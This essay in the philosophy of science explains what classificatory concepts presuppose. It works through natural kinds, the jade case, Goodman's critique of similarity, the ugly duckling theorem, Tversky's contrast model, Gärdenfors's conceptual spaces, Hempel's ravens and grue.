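# Classificatory concepts in science: what grouping cases under one term presupposes

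## What a scientific category claims about its members

A classificatory concept, or category, sorts cases into those that fall under it and those that do not. "Gold", "sunflower", "spiral galaxy" and "depression" are all categories. Every science has its own categories, and learning to apply them takes up a large part of a scientist's training. They change over time. Chemists no longer recognise phlogisticated air, as they did before Lavoisier, and biologists no longer count whales as fish.

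Philosophers discuss this subject using the term "natural kinds", which, according to Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023), has its earliest known use in the work of the Victorian logician John Venn. The word "natural" is slightly misleading, since elements that exist only in laboratories may also form natural kinds. The term is meant to contrast with arbitrary groupings, and one of Khalidi's examples of these is all atoms of elements whose English names start with "b". Boron, bromine and bismuth atoms belong to this grouping, but a chemist who knows only that an atom belongs to it can infer nothing further about how the atom behaves. Atoms of uranium-238, by contrast, have a great deal else in common. A kind is a category whose members are alike in more ways than those used to sort them. People make categories, but whether a category is also a kind depends on what its members are like.

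### Classificatory, comparative and quantitative concepts

Classificatory concepts, which sort things into groups, are the simplest kind of scientific concept. The logician Rudolf Carnap distinguished them from comparative and quantitative concepts, and *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, illustrates all three with heat. "Warm" is classificatory because a body either is warm or is not. "Warmer than" is comparative because it orders bodies without specifying how much they differ in warmth. "Has a temperature of 25 degrees centigrade" is quantitative because it assigns a number. Carnap observed that scientific concepts have often developed in this order.

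In 1959, Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science close to Carnap in outlook, described the same progression to an audience of psychiatrists and psychologists. According to Cooper and Blashfield's *The Myth of Hempel and the DSM-III*, he said that categorical classifications often give way to dimensional ones, which handle borderline cases better, and he thought this might also happen to the classification of mental disorders.

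Even a mature science needs categories, because they determine which other cases a measurement applies to, however exact it is. A physicist may measure a melting point to a hundredth of a degree, but she reports it as the melting point of gold, and a colleague can use her figure for a different lump only because that lump is also gold.

### The defining test and the further expectations

To apply a category, an investigator needs some way of telling what falls under it. Hempel recommended operational definitions, which give objective criteria by which any investigator can decide whether a term applies to a particular case. His example was "harder than", which mineralogists can define by the scratch test: the harder of two minerals scratches the softer. The third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-III of 1980, contains criteria of a similar sort. A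 clinician counts symptoms and makes the diagnosis if the patient has, say, three from a list of five. (Cooper and Blashfield deny that the manual's makers got the idea from Hempel, which many commentators had assumed.)

Doctors want to infer from a diagnosis what probably caused the condition, how it will develop and which treatment is likely to help, none of which is on the list of symptoms. Hempel treated this demand separately from the demand that clinicians agree on diagnoses, under the title "systematic import". He expected that as scientists formulated laws and theories, classifications based on observable characteristics would tend to give way to classifications based on theoretical ones. A category can lack systematic import even if clinicians agree on every patient it applies to, because they may still be unable to use what they learn about one patient to predict anything about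 the next.

Categories vary greatly in how much follows from passing the test for membership. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the example of gold. Whoever identifies a sample as gold can infer that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and that most acids will not affect it. A gardener who recognises a sunflower by its large yellow head and tall stem can expect it to grow best in full sun, and can also use it to draw arsenic or lead out of the soil, a use its appearance doesn't suggest. The category "green" supports far fewer inferences. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* includes among green things the Venus flytrap, guacamole, traffic lights and a 1978 Ford Mustang in dark jade paint. Anybody with normal sight can tell that these are green, but apart from facts about light, it is hard to think of anything else that a traffic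 light and a bowl of guacamole have in common because they are green.

The line between the test and the further expectations is less firm than these examples suggest. Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, held that no observation can verify even the statement "Here is a glass of water". He argued that "glass" and "water" denote bodies with law-like behaviour, which always goes beyond what anyone has seen. An observer sees something clear and shiny at one moment, from one side. Calling it water implies how it would behave if someone cooled it, heated it or stirred sugar into it, and calling the vessel glass implies something about what would happen if someone dropped it.

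Popper extended the point to words that look like plain reports, arguing that they also imply how a thing will behave. A chemist would not say that salt had dissolved in water unless he expected to recover it by evaporating the water. A doctor who is unsure whether a bone is broken tests whether it moves where it should not. Even calling a surface red attributes to it a disposition to reflect red light. "Soluble" and "breakable" are more obviously about dispositions than "dissolved" and "broken", but Popper considered this a difference of degree. If he is right, no test can conclusively establish that something belongs to a category, since "this is water" has an unlimited number of testable consequences and an observer can check only a few.

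Popper drew on this when he denied that repeated instances give any justification for a law and treated "this container contains water" as a hypothesis to test like any other. His account of general terms does not depend on that denial. One can accept that "water" goes beyond observation and still hold, as most working scientists seem to, that examined samples are evidence about unexamined ones.

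### Jade

The history of jade shows how such an expectation can fail even when everyone applies the word correctly. "Jade" is the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Longy points out in *Do we need two notions of natural kind* that until the 1860s the word had all the features of a term for a natural kind. People could not have told from the way they used it that it differed from "gold".

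In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim considers how the discovery that jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, affected the generalisation "Jade is green" (a simplification, since jade also comes in other colours). The generalisation had looked like a well-confirmed law, because people had examined a very large number of pieces and found them green. It turned out to be two laws joined together, "Jadeite is green" and "Nephrite is green". Now suppose every piece examined was jadeite. The observations would still support the first law as well as before, but they would provide no evidence for the second, even though every piece was jade and every one was green. A term is projectible when findings about some of its cases count as evidence about its other cases, and "jade" is not projectible in this sense.

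Kim supports this verdict by showing what follows if any two categories, however unrelated, could be joined by "or" and count as one for purposes of evidence. The generalisation that all emeralds are green is well confirmed, and every green emerald is also a green thing that is either an emerald or a ruby. So the emeralds would confirm "Everything that is an emerald or a ruby is green". That statement entails "All rubies are green", and whatever a well-confirmed statement entails must itself be well confirmed. Observing emeralds alone would therefore confirm a false claim about rubies.

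A category can support generalizations even if its description contains the word "or". We can describe emeralds as either African or non-African, and findings about the African ones still carry over to the rest. In Kim's view, this is because emeralds from different continents are similar in the way that matters, or at least because we believe they are. For minerals, the relevant similarity is in microstructure, on which many of their other important properties depend. If the investigators of the 1860s had discovered only that jade came from two different valleys, nobody would have had reason to withdraw any claims about jade.

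Jade is still a useful category for some purposes. Both minerals are tough and take a polish, and a carver's experience with one may well help with the other. But a density measured on jadeite will be too high for nephrite, and someone who knows only that both are called jade would have no reason to expect the difference. Longy concludes that philosophers need two notions of natural kind, a scientific one and a common one.

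### The argument in three premises

These points fit together into a short argument.

1. Any two cases resemble each other in countless respects, so resemblance alone settles no grouping.
2. Scientists use categories to carry findings from examined cases to unexamined ones.
3. Carrying a finding over is warranted only if something common to the cases makes them alike in further respects.

Therefore whoever uses a category in this way presupposes something common to its cases, and the presupposition can be false.

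Premise 1 implies that similarity alone doesn't explain why the cases belong together. Any two things are similar in some respect, meaning some property or measure by which we compare them. Popper added that for any finite set of things, however oddly chosen, we can with a little ingenuity find a point of view from which they are all alike. For example, jadeite and nephrite are alike from a shopper's point of view.

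Premise 2 accurately describes what scientists do with most of the categories in their theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the inferences that a category permits as one of the main reasons for calling it a natural kind.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Kim connects with an old maxim about induction, that similar things behave in similar ways. It is also the premise most open to dispute, because someone might hold that past success is enough to justify a category. The jade case counts against this view, since "jade" had worked for a long time. So does the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which fits every emerald examined so far as well as "green" does but yields absurd predictions about later ones.

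Someone can presuppose a thing, in the sense used in the conclusion, without believing it. A jade dealer in 1800 had no opinion about molecular structure, but his inferences from one piece to the next relied on a common ground, because they would have lost their support had he learned that there was none. He may have been perfectly reasonable in making them. Whether the common ground existed was a separate, factual question, which chemistry later answered.

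### An essence, or any common ground

The claim that members of a category have "something common" has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the members must share an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines as a property or set of properties necessary and sufficient for membership in the kind. The usual example is the atomic structure of gold. On the weak reading, any shared basis for likeness is enough, such as a common cause, common descent or a common probability of behaving in some way. Sunflowers resemble one another because they belong to one species, and what unites a species may be ancestry, interbreeding or a way of life in a certain environment, rather than a single property that every member has and every non-member lacks.

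The three premises support only the weak reading, as an example that Popper devised for another purpose shows. He imagined that moas, the giant extinct birds of New Zealand, had bodies capable of living sixty years or more, but that a virus on the islands killed every one of them before the age of fifty. "All moas die before reaching fifty" would then be true, but Popper argued that it would not be a law of nature, because a moa could have lived longer in better conditions. A naturalist who had recorded the ages at death of the first hundred birds on the islands would still have had good grounds to expect the next one to die before fifty. Her inference would have held because of the virus, which is no part of what makes a bird a moa. It would have been a mistake to expect the same of a moa hatched in a clean enclosure overseas, because a common ground of this weak sort supports inferences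 only about the cases it covers.

Premise 3 is not trivial even on the weak reading, which rules out likeness by coincidence. Cases can be alike without having anything that makes them alike. Kim mentions the statement "All the coins in my pockets are copper". It may well be true, but the only way to establish it is to check every coin. Nine copper coins are no evidence about the tenth, because the coins have nothing in common except the pocket. If their owner collects copper coins, however, that habit is the common ground, and the nine are evidence about the tenth.

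Philosophers have often asked for more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes two further conditions among the suggested marks of natural kinds. Kinds form a strict hierarchy, so that two kinds overlap only if one contains the other, and there is no smooth transition from one kind to the next. Chemical elements meet the second condition. Chlorine has seventeen protons and argon has eighteen, for example, with no element between them. The three premises require neither condition. A finding can carry from one clear case to another even if the category has borderline cases. The argument also doesn't depend on whether gold exists as an entity over and above all the pieces of gold, which makes no difference to what a chemist may infer.

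### Categories that carry no findings

Premise 2 does not hold for every category, and where it fails, the argument on either reading gives no reason to look for something the members have in common. "Footwear under $100" reflects a shopper's budget. "Cars manufactured in Germany" and "culinary vegetables" are not arbitrary, but they reflect human interests. A law that gives the vote to everybody over eighteen requires a way to establish people's ages, but an election official can apply it without supposing that voters have anything else in common.

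Lists of this type also occur in science. Leonelli (2012), in *Classificatory Theory in Biology*, gives the example of a biodiversity survey, where biologists order what they find by a definition of species chosen beforehand. She argues that ordering alone is not theorising. She contrasts the survey with the Gene Ontology, a controlled vocabulary that biologists use to label data about gene products. Its curators had to write a new definition of "gametogenesis", the formation of sex cells, to account for how the process differs between plants and animals. Their decisions about which data belong under one term affect what other researchers take those data to be evidence for.

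Even a mere name may presuppose a likeness among the things it covers. ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, quotes the philosopher Frederick Suppe's view that whenever we use a noun phrase, we class its subject as "importantly similar" to other things with the same name. But the important similarity may be only the one used for sorting. Shoes under $100 are similar in price, which is what matters to the shopper.

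The difference therefore lies in how people use a category, and they can use the same word both to identify things and to draw inferences about them. A customs officer who charges duty on jade needs only a way to recognise it, so the discovery that jade is two minerals doesn't affect his work. If he starts to detect fakes by comparing the density of each new piece with that of last year's samples, he needs all jade to have about the same density, but the two minerals differ in density.

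## Similarity: why resemblance alone does not settle the groups

Premise 1 is that any two things resemble each other in countless respects, so resemblance alone settles no grouping. For example, the customs officer who compares the density of this year's jade with that of last year's could have compared colour, price, shape or place of origin instead, and two pieces that are close in one of these respects may be far apart in another.

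The idea that resemblance alone does not settle how things are grouped is at least as old as Plato. *Similarity* (2010), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, quotes a passage in which Plato's Protagoras remarks that white in some way resembles black, and hard resembles soft. Protagoras adds that it isn't fair to call things alike because they have one point in common, however small. He assumes that some points of likeness count for more than others, and most of the modern debate is about where that difference comes from.

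### Naming the respect

Nelson Goodman made the best-known case against relying on resemblance in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). He argues that "similar" is an incomplete word, like "moves". A passenger asleep on a train moves relative to the track but not relative to her seat. Likewise, whether two suitcases at an airport check-in are similar depends on who is comparing them. A bystander notices shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passengers care about ownership and destination. Goodman also imagines three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, and one of water coloured red with a drop of vegetable dye. Most people would pair the two colourless liquids, but a thirsty person would pair the two glasses of water.

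The comparison with motion holds only up to a point, because a frame of reference completes a statement about motion, whereas naming the respect in which things are similar, in Goodman's view, makes the talk of similarity redundant. To say that two stones are similar in being green is just to say that both are green. He concluded that "is similar to" is little more than "a blank to be filled". Anyone who explains a category by the similarity of its members still has to say which property fills the blank, and that property then provides the explanation.

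Prediction has the same problem. Suppose a physicist measures the conductivity of a metal at several temperatures and her readings lie on a straight line. She expects the next reading to lie on the line too, since it would then be like the others. But a curve can pass through the same points and then leave the line, and a later reading on that curve would also be like the earlier ones, because they all lie on the curve. Whatever the next value is, some curve passes through it and all the earlier points. The future is therefore certain to resemble the past in some way, but we can't use this to predict the next reading until we specify which way.

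Likeness between pairs doesn't guarantee likeness across a group. Goodman's example is a set of three discs. One is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and the third half yellow and half red. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour belongs to all three. A classifier who admits each new case because it resembles some earlier member could easily build a group like this.

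Psychologists took up the argument because many of their theories explained concepts by similarity. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in 1985 that a plum and a lawnmower have endless attributes in common. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001, and so on. Neither existed ten million years ago, neither can hear well, and a person can drop either of them. *Respects for Similarity* (1993), by Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, restates Murphy and Medin's conclusion that the explanation lies in how the attributes are selected, and that similarity is at least as much a result of having a concept as a cause of it.

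When people judge how alike two things are, they normally ignore attributes such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms, but they do so because of what the comparison is for. The likeness is real, and an engineer deciding what may cross a bridge would care about it.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting shared properties cannot explain why two plums are more alike than a plum and a lawnmower if every way of sorting things counts as a property. In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that, on this assumption, the two plums share no more properties than the plum and the lawnmower do. He named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because it seems to imply that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

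In a short version of the argument, Goodman supposes a world of n things in which every set of those things counts as a property, namely the property of belonging to that set.

1. To form a set, go through the n things and decide for each one whether it is in or out. That takes n decisions with two options each, so there are 2^n sets. (Goodman leaves out the empty set, which makes no difference to what things share.)
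2. Pick any two things, a and b. They share a property when both are in the set. Putting both in settles two of the decisions and leaves n − 2 open, so a and b share exactly 2^(n−2) properties.
3. Putting a in and leaving b out also settles two decisions. So a has 2^(n−2) properties that b lacks, and b has 2^(n−2) that a lacks.
4. These steps work for any choice of a and b, so every pair has the same number of shared properties and the same number of unshared ones.

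With two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, there are eight sets, and each pair shares two of them.

| Pair | Sets with both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B}, {A, B, D} | {A}, {A, D} | {B}, {B, D} | {D}, { } |
| A and D | {A, D}, {A, B, D} | {A}, {A, B} | {D}, {B, D} | {B}, { } |
| B and D | {B, D}, {A, B, D} | {B}, {A, B} | {D}, {A, D} | {A}, { } |

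The set {A, B} corresponds to being a swan, a property that A and B share and the duckling, D, lacks. But {A, D} counts equally as a property, and A shares it with the duckling and not with B, so A has as many properties in common with the duckling as with B.

Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) presents a version of Watanabe's argument that counts predicates, meaning descriptions that are true or false of a thing. This version meets the objection that {A, D} is only a list. If we describe birds only by whether they are white and whether they have long necks, there are four complete descriptions. Every predicate, such as "white", amounts to a choice of which complete descriptions to include, so there are 2^4, or 16, predicates.

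Four predicates are true of both a white, long-necked swan and a white, short-necked duck: "white", "white or long-necked", "white or short-necked" and the trivial one that is true of every bird. A dark, short-necked duckling differs from the swan in both colour and neck, but it also shares four predicates with it: "white if and only if long-necked", "white or short-necked", "dark or long-necked" and the trivial one. Whenever two birds differ on a plain predicate, they share enough contrived ones to keep the total at four.

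If we measure the resemblance between two things by dividing the number of properties they share by the number that at least one of them has, the result is 2^(n−2) / (3 × 2^(n−2)), where n is now the number of complete descriptions. This equals one third for any two things whose descriptions differ, so by this measure a raven resembles a desk as much as it resembles a magpie.

This absurd result follows from the arithmetic only if we also assume that every possible predicate, however contrived, corresponds to a property, and that resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't. The "grue" problem depends on similarly accepting contrived predicates, and Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, brought Goodman's emerald example and his own duckling example under one general theorem.

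### Three escapes and what they cost

James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, whom Blumson quotes, come close to accepting the result. In a book on biodiversity, they argue that classifying by overall similarity is hopeless. If any characteristic may count, they say, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike. Blumson thinks an argument with such large consequences should be examined closely, and he considers three ways of resisting it.

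The theorem's result is absurd even with finitely many predicates, since the example of the two swans and the duckling required only eight sets. There are infinitely many possible predicates ("is one year old", "is two years old" and so on), but extending the theorem to infinitely many requires assuming, among other things, that joining any infinite collection of them with "or" yields a further predicate. A critic could deny this assumption, but the puzzle would remain in the finite case.

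A more popular reply is that "white if and only if long-necked" doesn't name a real property. Blue does seem more like purple than like yellow, whatever respects someone might invent to reverse the order. On this view, the world has relatively few real properties, and things resemble each other by sharing them. It is hard to say which properties these are. The philosopher David Lewis looked to fundamental physics, but ravens and magpies don't typically resemble each other in properties like mass and charge. Removing only the predicates that are true of nothing leaves every pair with a resemblance of one third. Keeping only the complete descriptions is too drastic, since any two things that differ at all would then have a resemblance of zero.

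David Armstrong proposed a stock of intermediate size. On his view, joining two different real properties with "or" never gives a real property, and neither does negating one, but joining two with "and" does if something has both. Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that these rules fail. If a tile is red and square, and both are real properties, then "red and square" is a real property too. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", and Armstrong agrees that equivalent predicates stand for one property. Red is therefore an "or" combination of two real properties, which the rules forbid unless the two are the same. So red must be the same property as red-and-square. By the same steps, so must square, which makes red and square the same property. The argument works for any two real properties of any one thing, so nothing has more than one, and different things again share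 none. Blumson claims that enough sparse theories fail to make the trouble look like no accident, not that all of them do.

The remaining option, which Blumson prefers, is to deny that resemblance is a count of shared properties. Properties instead have weights, and sharing a heavier one adds more to resemblance. The sparse view becomes a special case in which real properties have a weight of one and the rest have a weight of zero. Blumson proposes that an "and" combination should weigh at least as much as each of its parts, and an "or" combination at most as much. He therefore sets the weight of a predicate a at 1 − p(a), where p runs from zero to one, so a predicate true of everything has a p of one and weighs nothing. The function p behaves like a probability except that, when a and b exclude each other, p(a or b) may be greater than p(a) + p(b) instead of equal to it. This allows "red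 or orange" to weigh more than "yellow or purple" even if all four colours have the same weight, as Blumson thinks it should, because red things and orange things look alike.

Weighting the properties also creates a problem. A two-kilogram object is more like a three-kilogram object than a ten-kilogram one, so some property that only the lighter two share, such as having a mass between one and four kilograms, must have positive weight. But they also share every narrower property of the form "between one and r kilograms", for each r between three and four. There are infinitely many of these properties, each with at least as much weight as the first, so their total weight is infinite and the weighted proportion of shared properties is undefined.

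Blumson's rules also do not fix the weights. He leaves open whether the weights reflect what matters to the people comparing, as Goodman thought, or how natural the properties are in themselves, as Lewis thought. Even an objective relation of resemblance might leave some comparisons without an answer. *Objective overall resemblance* (2025) defines two things as incomparable to a third when neither is more similar to it and they are not equally similar to it.

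### Tversky's contrast model

Psychologists needed weights for a practical reason, since they wanted to predict which things people would judge to be similar. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed what he called the contrast model. Let A be the set of features of a thing a, and B the set of features of b, where a feature is any attribute on which people might compare them. The similarity of a to b is then

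S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B contains those that only a has, and B − A contains those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The non-negative numbers θ, α and β set how much the shared features add to the similarity and how much the unshared ones subtract from it.

Tversky illustrates feature matching with block letters, treating their strokes as features. E has four strokes, F has three of the same four, and I has only the upright. If f counts strokes and θ, α and β are all one, the similarity of E to F is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2 and that of E to I is 1 − 3 − 0 = −2, so E is more like F. But Tversky warns that an adequate description of shapes should include global properties such as symmetry. E and I each look the same when flipped top to bottom, but F doesn't. If this symmetry counts for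 as much as w strokes, the similarity of E to F becomes 2 − w and that of E to I becomes w − 2. If w is greater than two, E is more like I, although the letters and the formula haven't changed.

The model predicts people's judgments fairly well. In one study, 48 people rated the similarity of every pair among twelve vehicles, and 40 others listed each vehicle's features. Counts of shared and unshared features correlated with the ratings at 0.72. When Tversky took account of how many people had mentioned each feature, the correlation rose to 0.87. The model also allows similarity to be asymmetric, which distance can't be. Of 69 people, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than that China is similar to North Korea. The model gives the same result if α is greater than β, because the unshared features of the country being compared then count more heavily, which makes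 the less prominent country more similar to the prominent one than the prominent one is to it.

The weight people give a feature can also shift while the question stays the same. Tversky asked one group of students whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When he replaced Poland with Norway for another group, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. He proposed that people first sort the countries into clusters, then give more weight to the features that separate the clusters. Norway goes naturally with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. If he is right, the way people classify things partly produces the similarities they see, so similarity can't fully explain how they classify.

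Applying the formula also requires an existing list of features. Tversky acknowledged that people extract a short list of relevant features from everything they know about a thing before making the comparison his model describes. *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify the features themselves by judging similarity, so nobody can define them in advance or apart from a context.

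Medin and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that the respects in which things are judged similar vary, but argue that they do so systematically, and that comparing two things does much to determine which respects matter. People judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when the experimenter mentioned pets than when the experimenter gave no context. Asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically says that both are round and fluffy, whereas an adult says that both hold water and give it back. These regularities make similarity a legitimate subject for psychology, but they don't show that the respects people settle on are the ones scientists should use.

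### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), went back to an older idea that similar things are close together in a space, but gave up the assumption that one space serves for every comparison. Colour has its own space, and so do weight, pitch and shape. The context determines which spaces matter and how far to stretch each axis. In the simplest case, the distance between x and y is

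d(x, y) = √(Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are their positions on axis i and wᵢ is the weight of that axis. The smaller the distance, the more similar they are.

In Gärdenfors's account, natural concepts correspond to convex regions of such a space. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. "Between one and four kilograms" is convex, but "under one kilogram or over nine" isn't, because a five-kilogram weight lies between two members and is not itself a member. People can form convex regions by learning each concept from a typical example, or prototype, and assigning each new case to the nearest prototype. With the distance above, the points nearer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Each concept's region is the set of points on its prototype's side of every such boundary, which makes it convex.

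Blumson argues in *Naturalness and Convex Class Nominalism* that picking out real properties as convex regions doesn't solve the problem with Armstrong's method. This is an objection to measuring resemblance by counting convex regions. Gärdenfors measures it by distance, so the ugly duckling theorem doesn't apply to his account.

Measuring similarity as distance requires choosing the axes and their scales. For example, a piece of green jadeite can be compared with a piece of white jadeite and a piece of green nephrite on two axes, one for density and one for colour, where green is 1 and white is 0. Jadeite has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre and nephrite about 3.0. If the axes have equal weight, the green jadeite is 1 unit from the white jadeite and 0.3 from the nephrite, so it goes with the nephrite. In kilograms per cubic metre, the densities are about 3,300 and 3,000.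 The green jadeite is then 300 units from the nephrite but still 1 from the white jadeite, so it goes with the white jadeite. Because a change of units alone can change the groups, choosing between them requires deciding how much density matters relative to colour.

Even when we compare cases in only one respect, such as pitch, we still have to choose how to measure their similarity. Goodman asked whether middle C is more like the D next to it or the C an octave above. The D is closer in frequency, but a musician who hears the two Cs as the same note has good reason to use a different measure.

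### Where the hypothesis enters

Goodman went too far in concluding that similarity, as philosophers use it, tends either to vanish under analysis or to presuppose what it was meant to explain. The contrast model and conceptual spaces both define similarity exactly for a given context, and both allow for the shifts he described. His counting argument applies to neither, because neither treats every set of things as a property of equal weight. Being relative to a context is not a defect either, since motion is also relative and, as Goodman noted, physicists still talk about it. He was right, though, that someone has to supply the respects and the weights, which no formula for similarity does by itself.

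In the 1960s and 1970s, numerical taxonomists used newly available computers to sort organisms by overall similarity, hoping to produce classifications that didn't depend on theory. *Similarity* recounts that their methods were rigorous but produced too many different classifications. The groups changed with the choice of principal components, the summary measurements into which the taxonomists condensed their data. They also changed with the threshold for how similar two organisms had to be. Bacteriologists tended to use 70%, while other biologists chose 90%, 95% or even 99%. The same algorithms are now standard tools for comparing genetic sequences.

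The choices don't have to be arbitrary. People start with a sense of similarity that Quine considered as basic as anything in thought and language, and they can change what they attend to as they learn more. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which physics novices sorted problems by their surface features and experts sorted them by the underlying principles. Both novices and experts put similar problems together, but the experts' groups are better for a physicist because the same method usually solves problems that fall under the same principle. That is a claim about the problems, and it could have been false.

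Similarity can guide classification once someone has decided which properties to compare and how much weight to give each. A scientist who makes these choices in order to learn about new cases is making a hypothesis. For example, a mineralogist who gives density more weight than colour supposes that stones of similar density will also be alike in ways she hasn't measured.

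## Projectibility: which categories carry findings to new cases

A hypothesis like the mineralogist's holds for some categories and fails for others, and in 1843 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill described the difference. White things, he wrote, have nothing in common except whiteness and whatever follows from it. Magnus (2015), in *John Stuart Mill on Taxonomy and Natural Kinds*, gives the example that no white thing is transparent. Nobody would set out to investigate what else snow, chalk and swans share. Chemists need only a few tests to recognise a sample of phosphorus or sulphur, but they have gone on finding further properties common to all samples and don't expect to finish. Mill called a class like phosphorus a Kind, which he defined as a class that differs from all others by "an indeterminate multitude of properties not derivable from one another".

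Suppose a chemist heats a lump of phosphorus and it catches fire. She expects the phosphorus in a colleague's jar to do the same, although she knows only that it passes the usual tests for phosphorus. On Magnus's reading, Mill needed Kinds to explain why this expectation could be justified. If phosphorus is a Kind, whatever passes the tests also has the countless other properties of phosphorus. Heating her colleague's sample is then another instance of the same cause, so she can expect the same effect.

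M. H. Towry, attacking Mill's doctrine in 1887, argued that nature contains neither the class of white things nor the class of horses, and that people made both by picking out things that are alike in one point or in several. Towry also thought that Kinds differ from other classes at most in degree, because nature is full of intermediate cases. Magnus replies on Mill's behalf that if nothing in the world distinguished phosphorus from an arbitrary class such as phosphorus-or-sandwiches, a chemist would have no more reason to generalise about one than about the other. That seems right, but it doesn't refute Towry's point about degree, because a chemist can have much better reason to generalise about phosphorus than about sandwiches even if a continuous range of classes lies between them.

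Mill's definition also requires more than the chemist's inference needs. He held that a class is not a Kind if its common properties all follow from a few primary ones. The American philosopher Charles Peirce later objected that scientists try to account for every property they study, and if they succeeded, the class would no longer count as a Kind on Mill's definition. Chemists now derive much of the behaviour of phosphorus from its fifteen protons and the arrangement of its electrons, and this makes them trust their inferences about it more. A class that falls well short of being a Kind can also carry findings to new cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, negatively charged things do not form a kind, yet experiments on a few of them are good evidence that any two will repel each other.

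Scientists use categories such as "phosphorus" to project findings from the cases they have examined to new ones, but even a good category supports this for some properties and not others. White phosphorus catches fire in air a little above room temperature, while red phosphorus, a form of the same element, doesn't ignite below about 240°C. A chemist who had tested only the white form would be wrong to predict that a sample of the red form would ignite at the same temperature. If she had measured the atomic weight instead, her result would have held for both. Mill was aware that properties differ in this way. He asked why one careful experiment on a new substance satisfies chemists, while any number of black crows leaves open the possibility of a white one, and he thought that whoever could answer this had solved the problem of induction.

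### Hempel's ravens

In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that it is hard to say even what counts as a favourable instance of a generalisation. It seems obvious that a black raven supports "All ravens are black", and that whatever supports a statement also supports any logically equivalent statement. But "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens", which a green leaf seems to support because it is a non-black non-raven. The leaf would then also support "All ravens are black", so an ornithologist could apparently gather evidence about the colour of ravens without looking at any.

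Hempel accepted the conclusion that a green leaf gives some support to "all ravens are black". He thought it sounded absurd only because we already know that a leaf isn't a raven before we count it as evidence. If we knew only that a hidden object was not black, and then checked whether it was a raven, the result could refute the generalisation. Finding that it was not a raven would therefore give the generalisation some support.

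A small calculation supports his view. Suppose there are a hundred ravens, and either all are black or exactly one is white. A raven drawn at random is certain to be black if they all are, and has a probability of 0.99 of being black if one is white, so drawing a black raven slightly favours the generalisation. Now suppose there are a million non-black things and somebody draws one at random. It is certain not to be a raven if all ravens are black, and has a probability of 0.999999 of not being one if one raven is white. Drawing a non-black thing that is not a raven, such as a leaf, therefore also favours the generalisation, but only about a ten-thousandth as much as drawing a black raven.

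In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. Quine denied that a green leaf is evidence that all ravens are black. "Raven" and "black" are projectible, but he argued that the complement of a projectible term, meaning the term for everything it leaves out, need not be. On his view, a black raven supports both "All ravens are black" and the equivalent "All non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf supports neither of these, only "All leaves are green".

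Hempel and Quine are closer than they seem, because whether a leaf is evidence that all ravens are black depends largely on how it was found. A botanist who goes out to pick leaves could not have come back with a raven, so her leaf tests nothing about ravens. A leaf drawn at random from all non-black things does provide a test, though a weak one, because the draw could have produced a raven. Non-black things have nothing in common that would otherwise make a leaf informative about a bird.

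The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1967 that a black raven can count against the generalisation that all ravens are black. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first contains a hundred black ravens, no ravens of any other colour, and a million other birds. The second contains a thousand black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so drawing one is evidence that not all ravens are black. Good's example is artificial, but it shows that whether a favourable instance supports a generalisation depends on what else we know.

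### Grue

Nelson Goodman's puzzle, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), arises even for instances that seem beyond dispute. A thing is grue if it is examined before some future date, say 1 January 2030, and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If only favourable instances matter, "All emeralds are grue" has as much support as "All emeralds are green".

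The two generalisations lead to different predictions about an emerald that a miner digs up in March 2030. It will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue, since nobody examined it before the date. Neither generalisation implies that any stone changes colour. Both predictions rest on the same examined emeralds, and it is difficult to say why nobody takes the second one seriously.

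One proposal is that science should project only terms that are free of dates, which would rule out "grue" because it mentions a time and allow "green" because it does not. Rudolf Carnap gave a version of this reply. Goodman responded with a companion word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2030 and to green things not examined before then.

| | Green things | Blue things |
|---|---|---|
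| Someone examined them before 2030 | grue | bleen |
| Nobody examined them before 2030 | bleen | grue |

A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could use the same table to define our words. For her, a thing is green if someone examined it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody did and it is bleen, so "green" is the term whose definition mentions a date. Which term looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with, so we cannot use the form of the definitions to distinguish the good term from the bad one.

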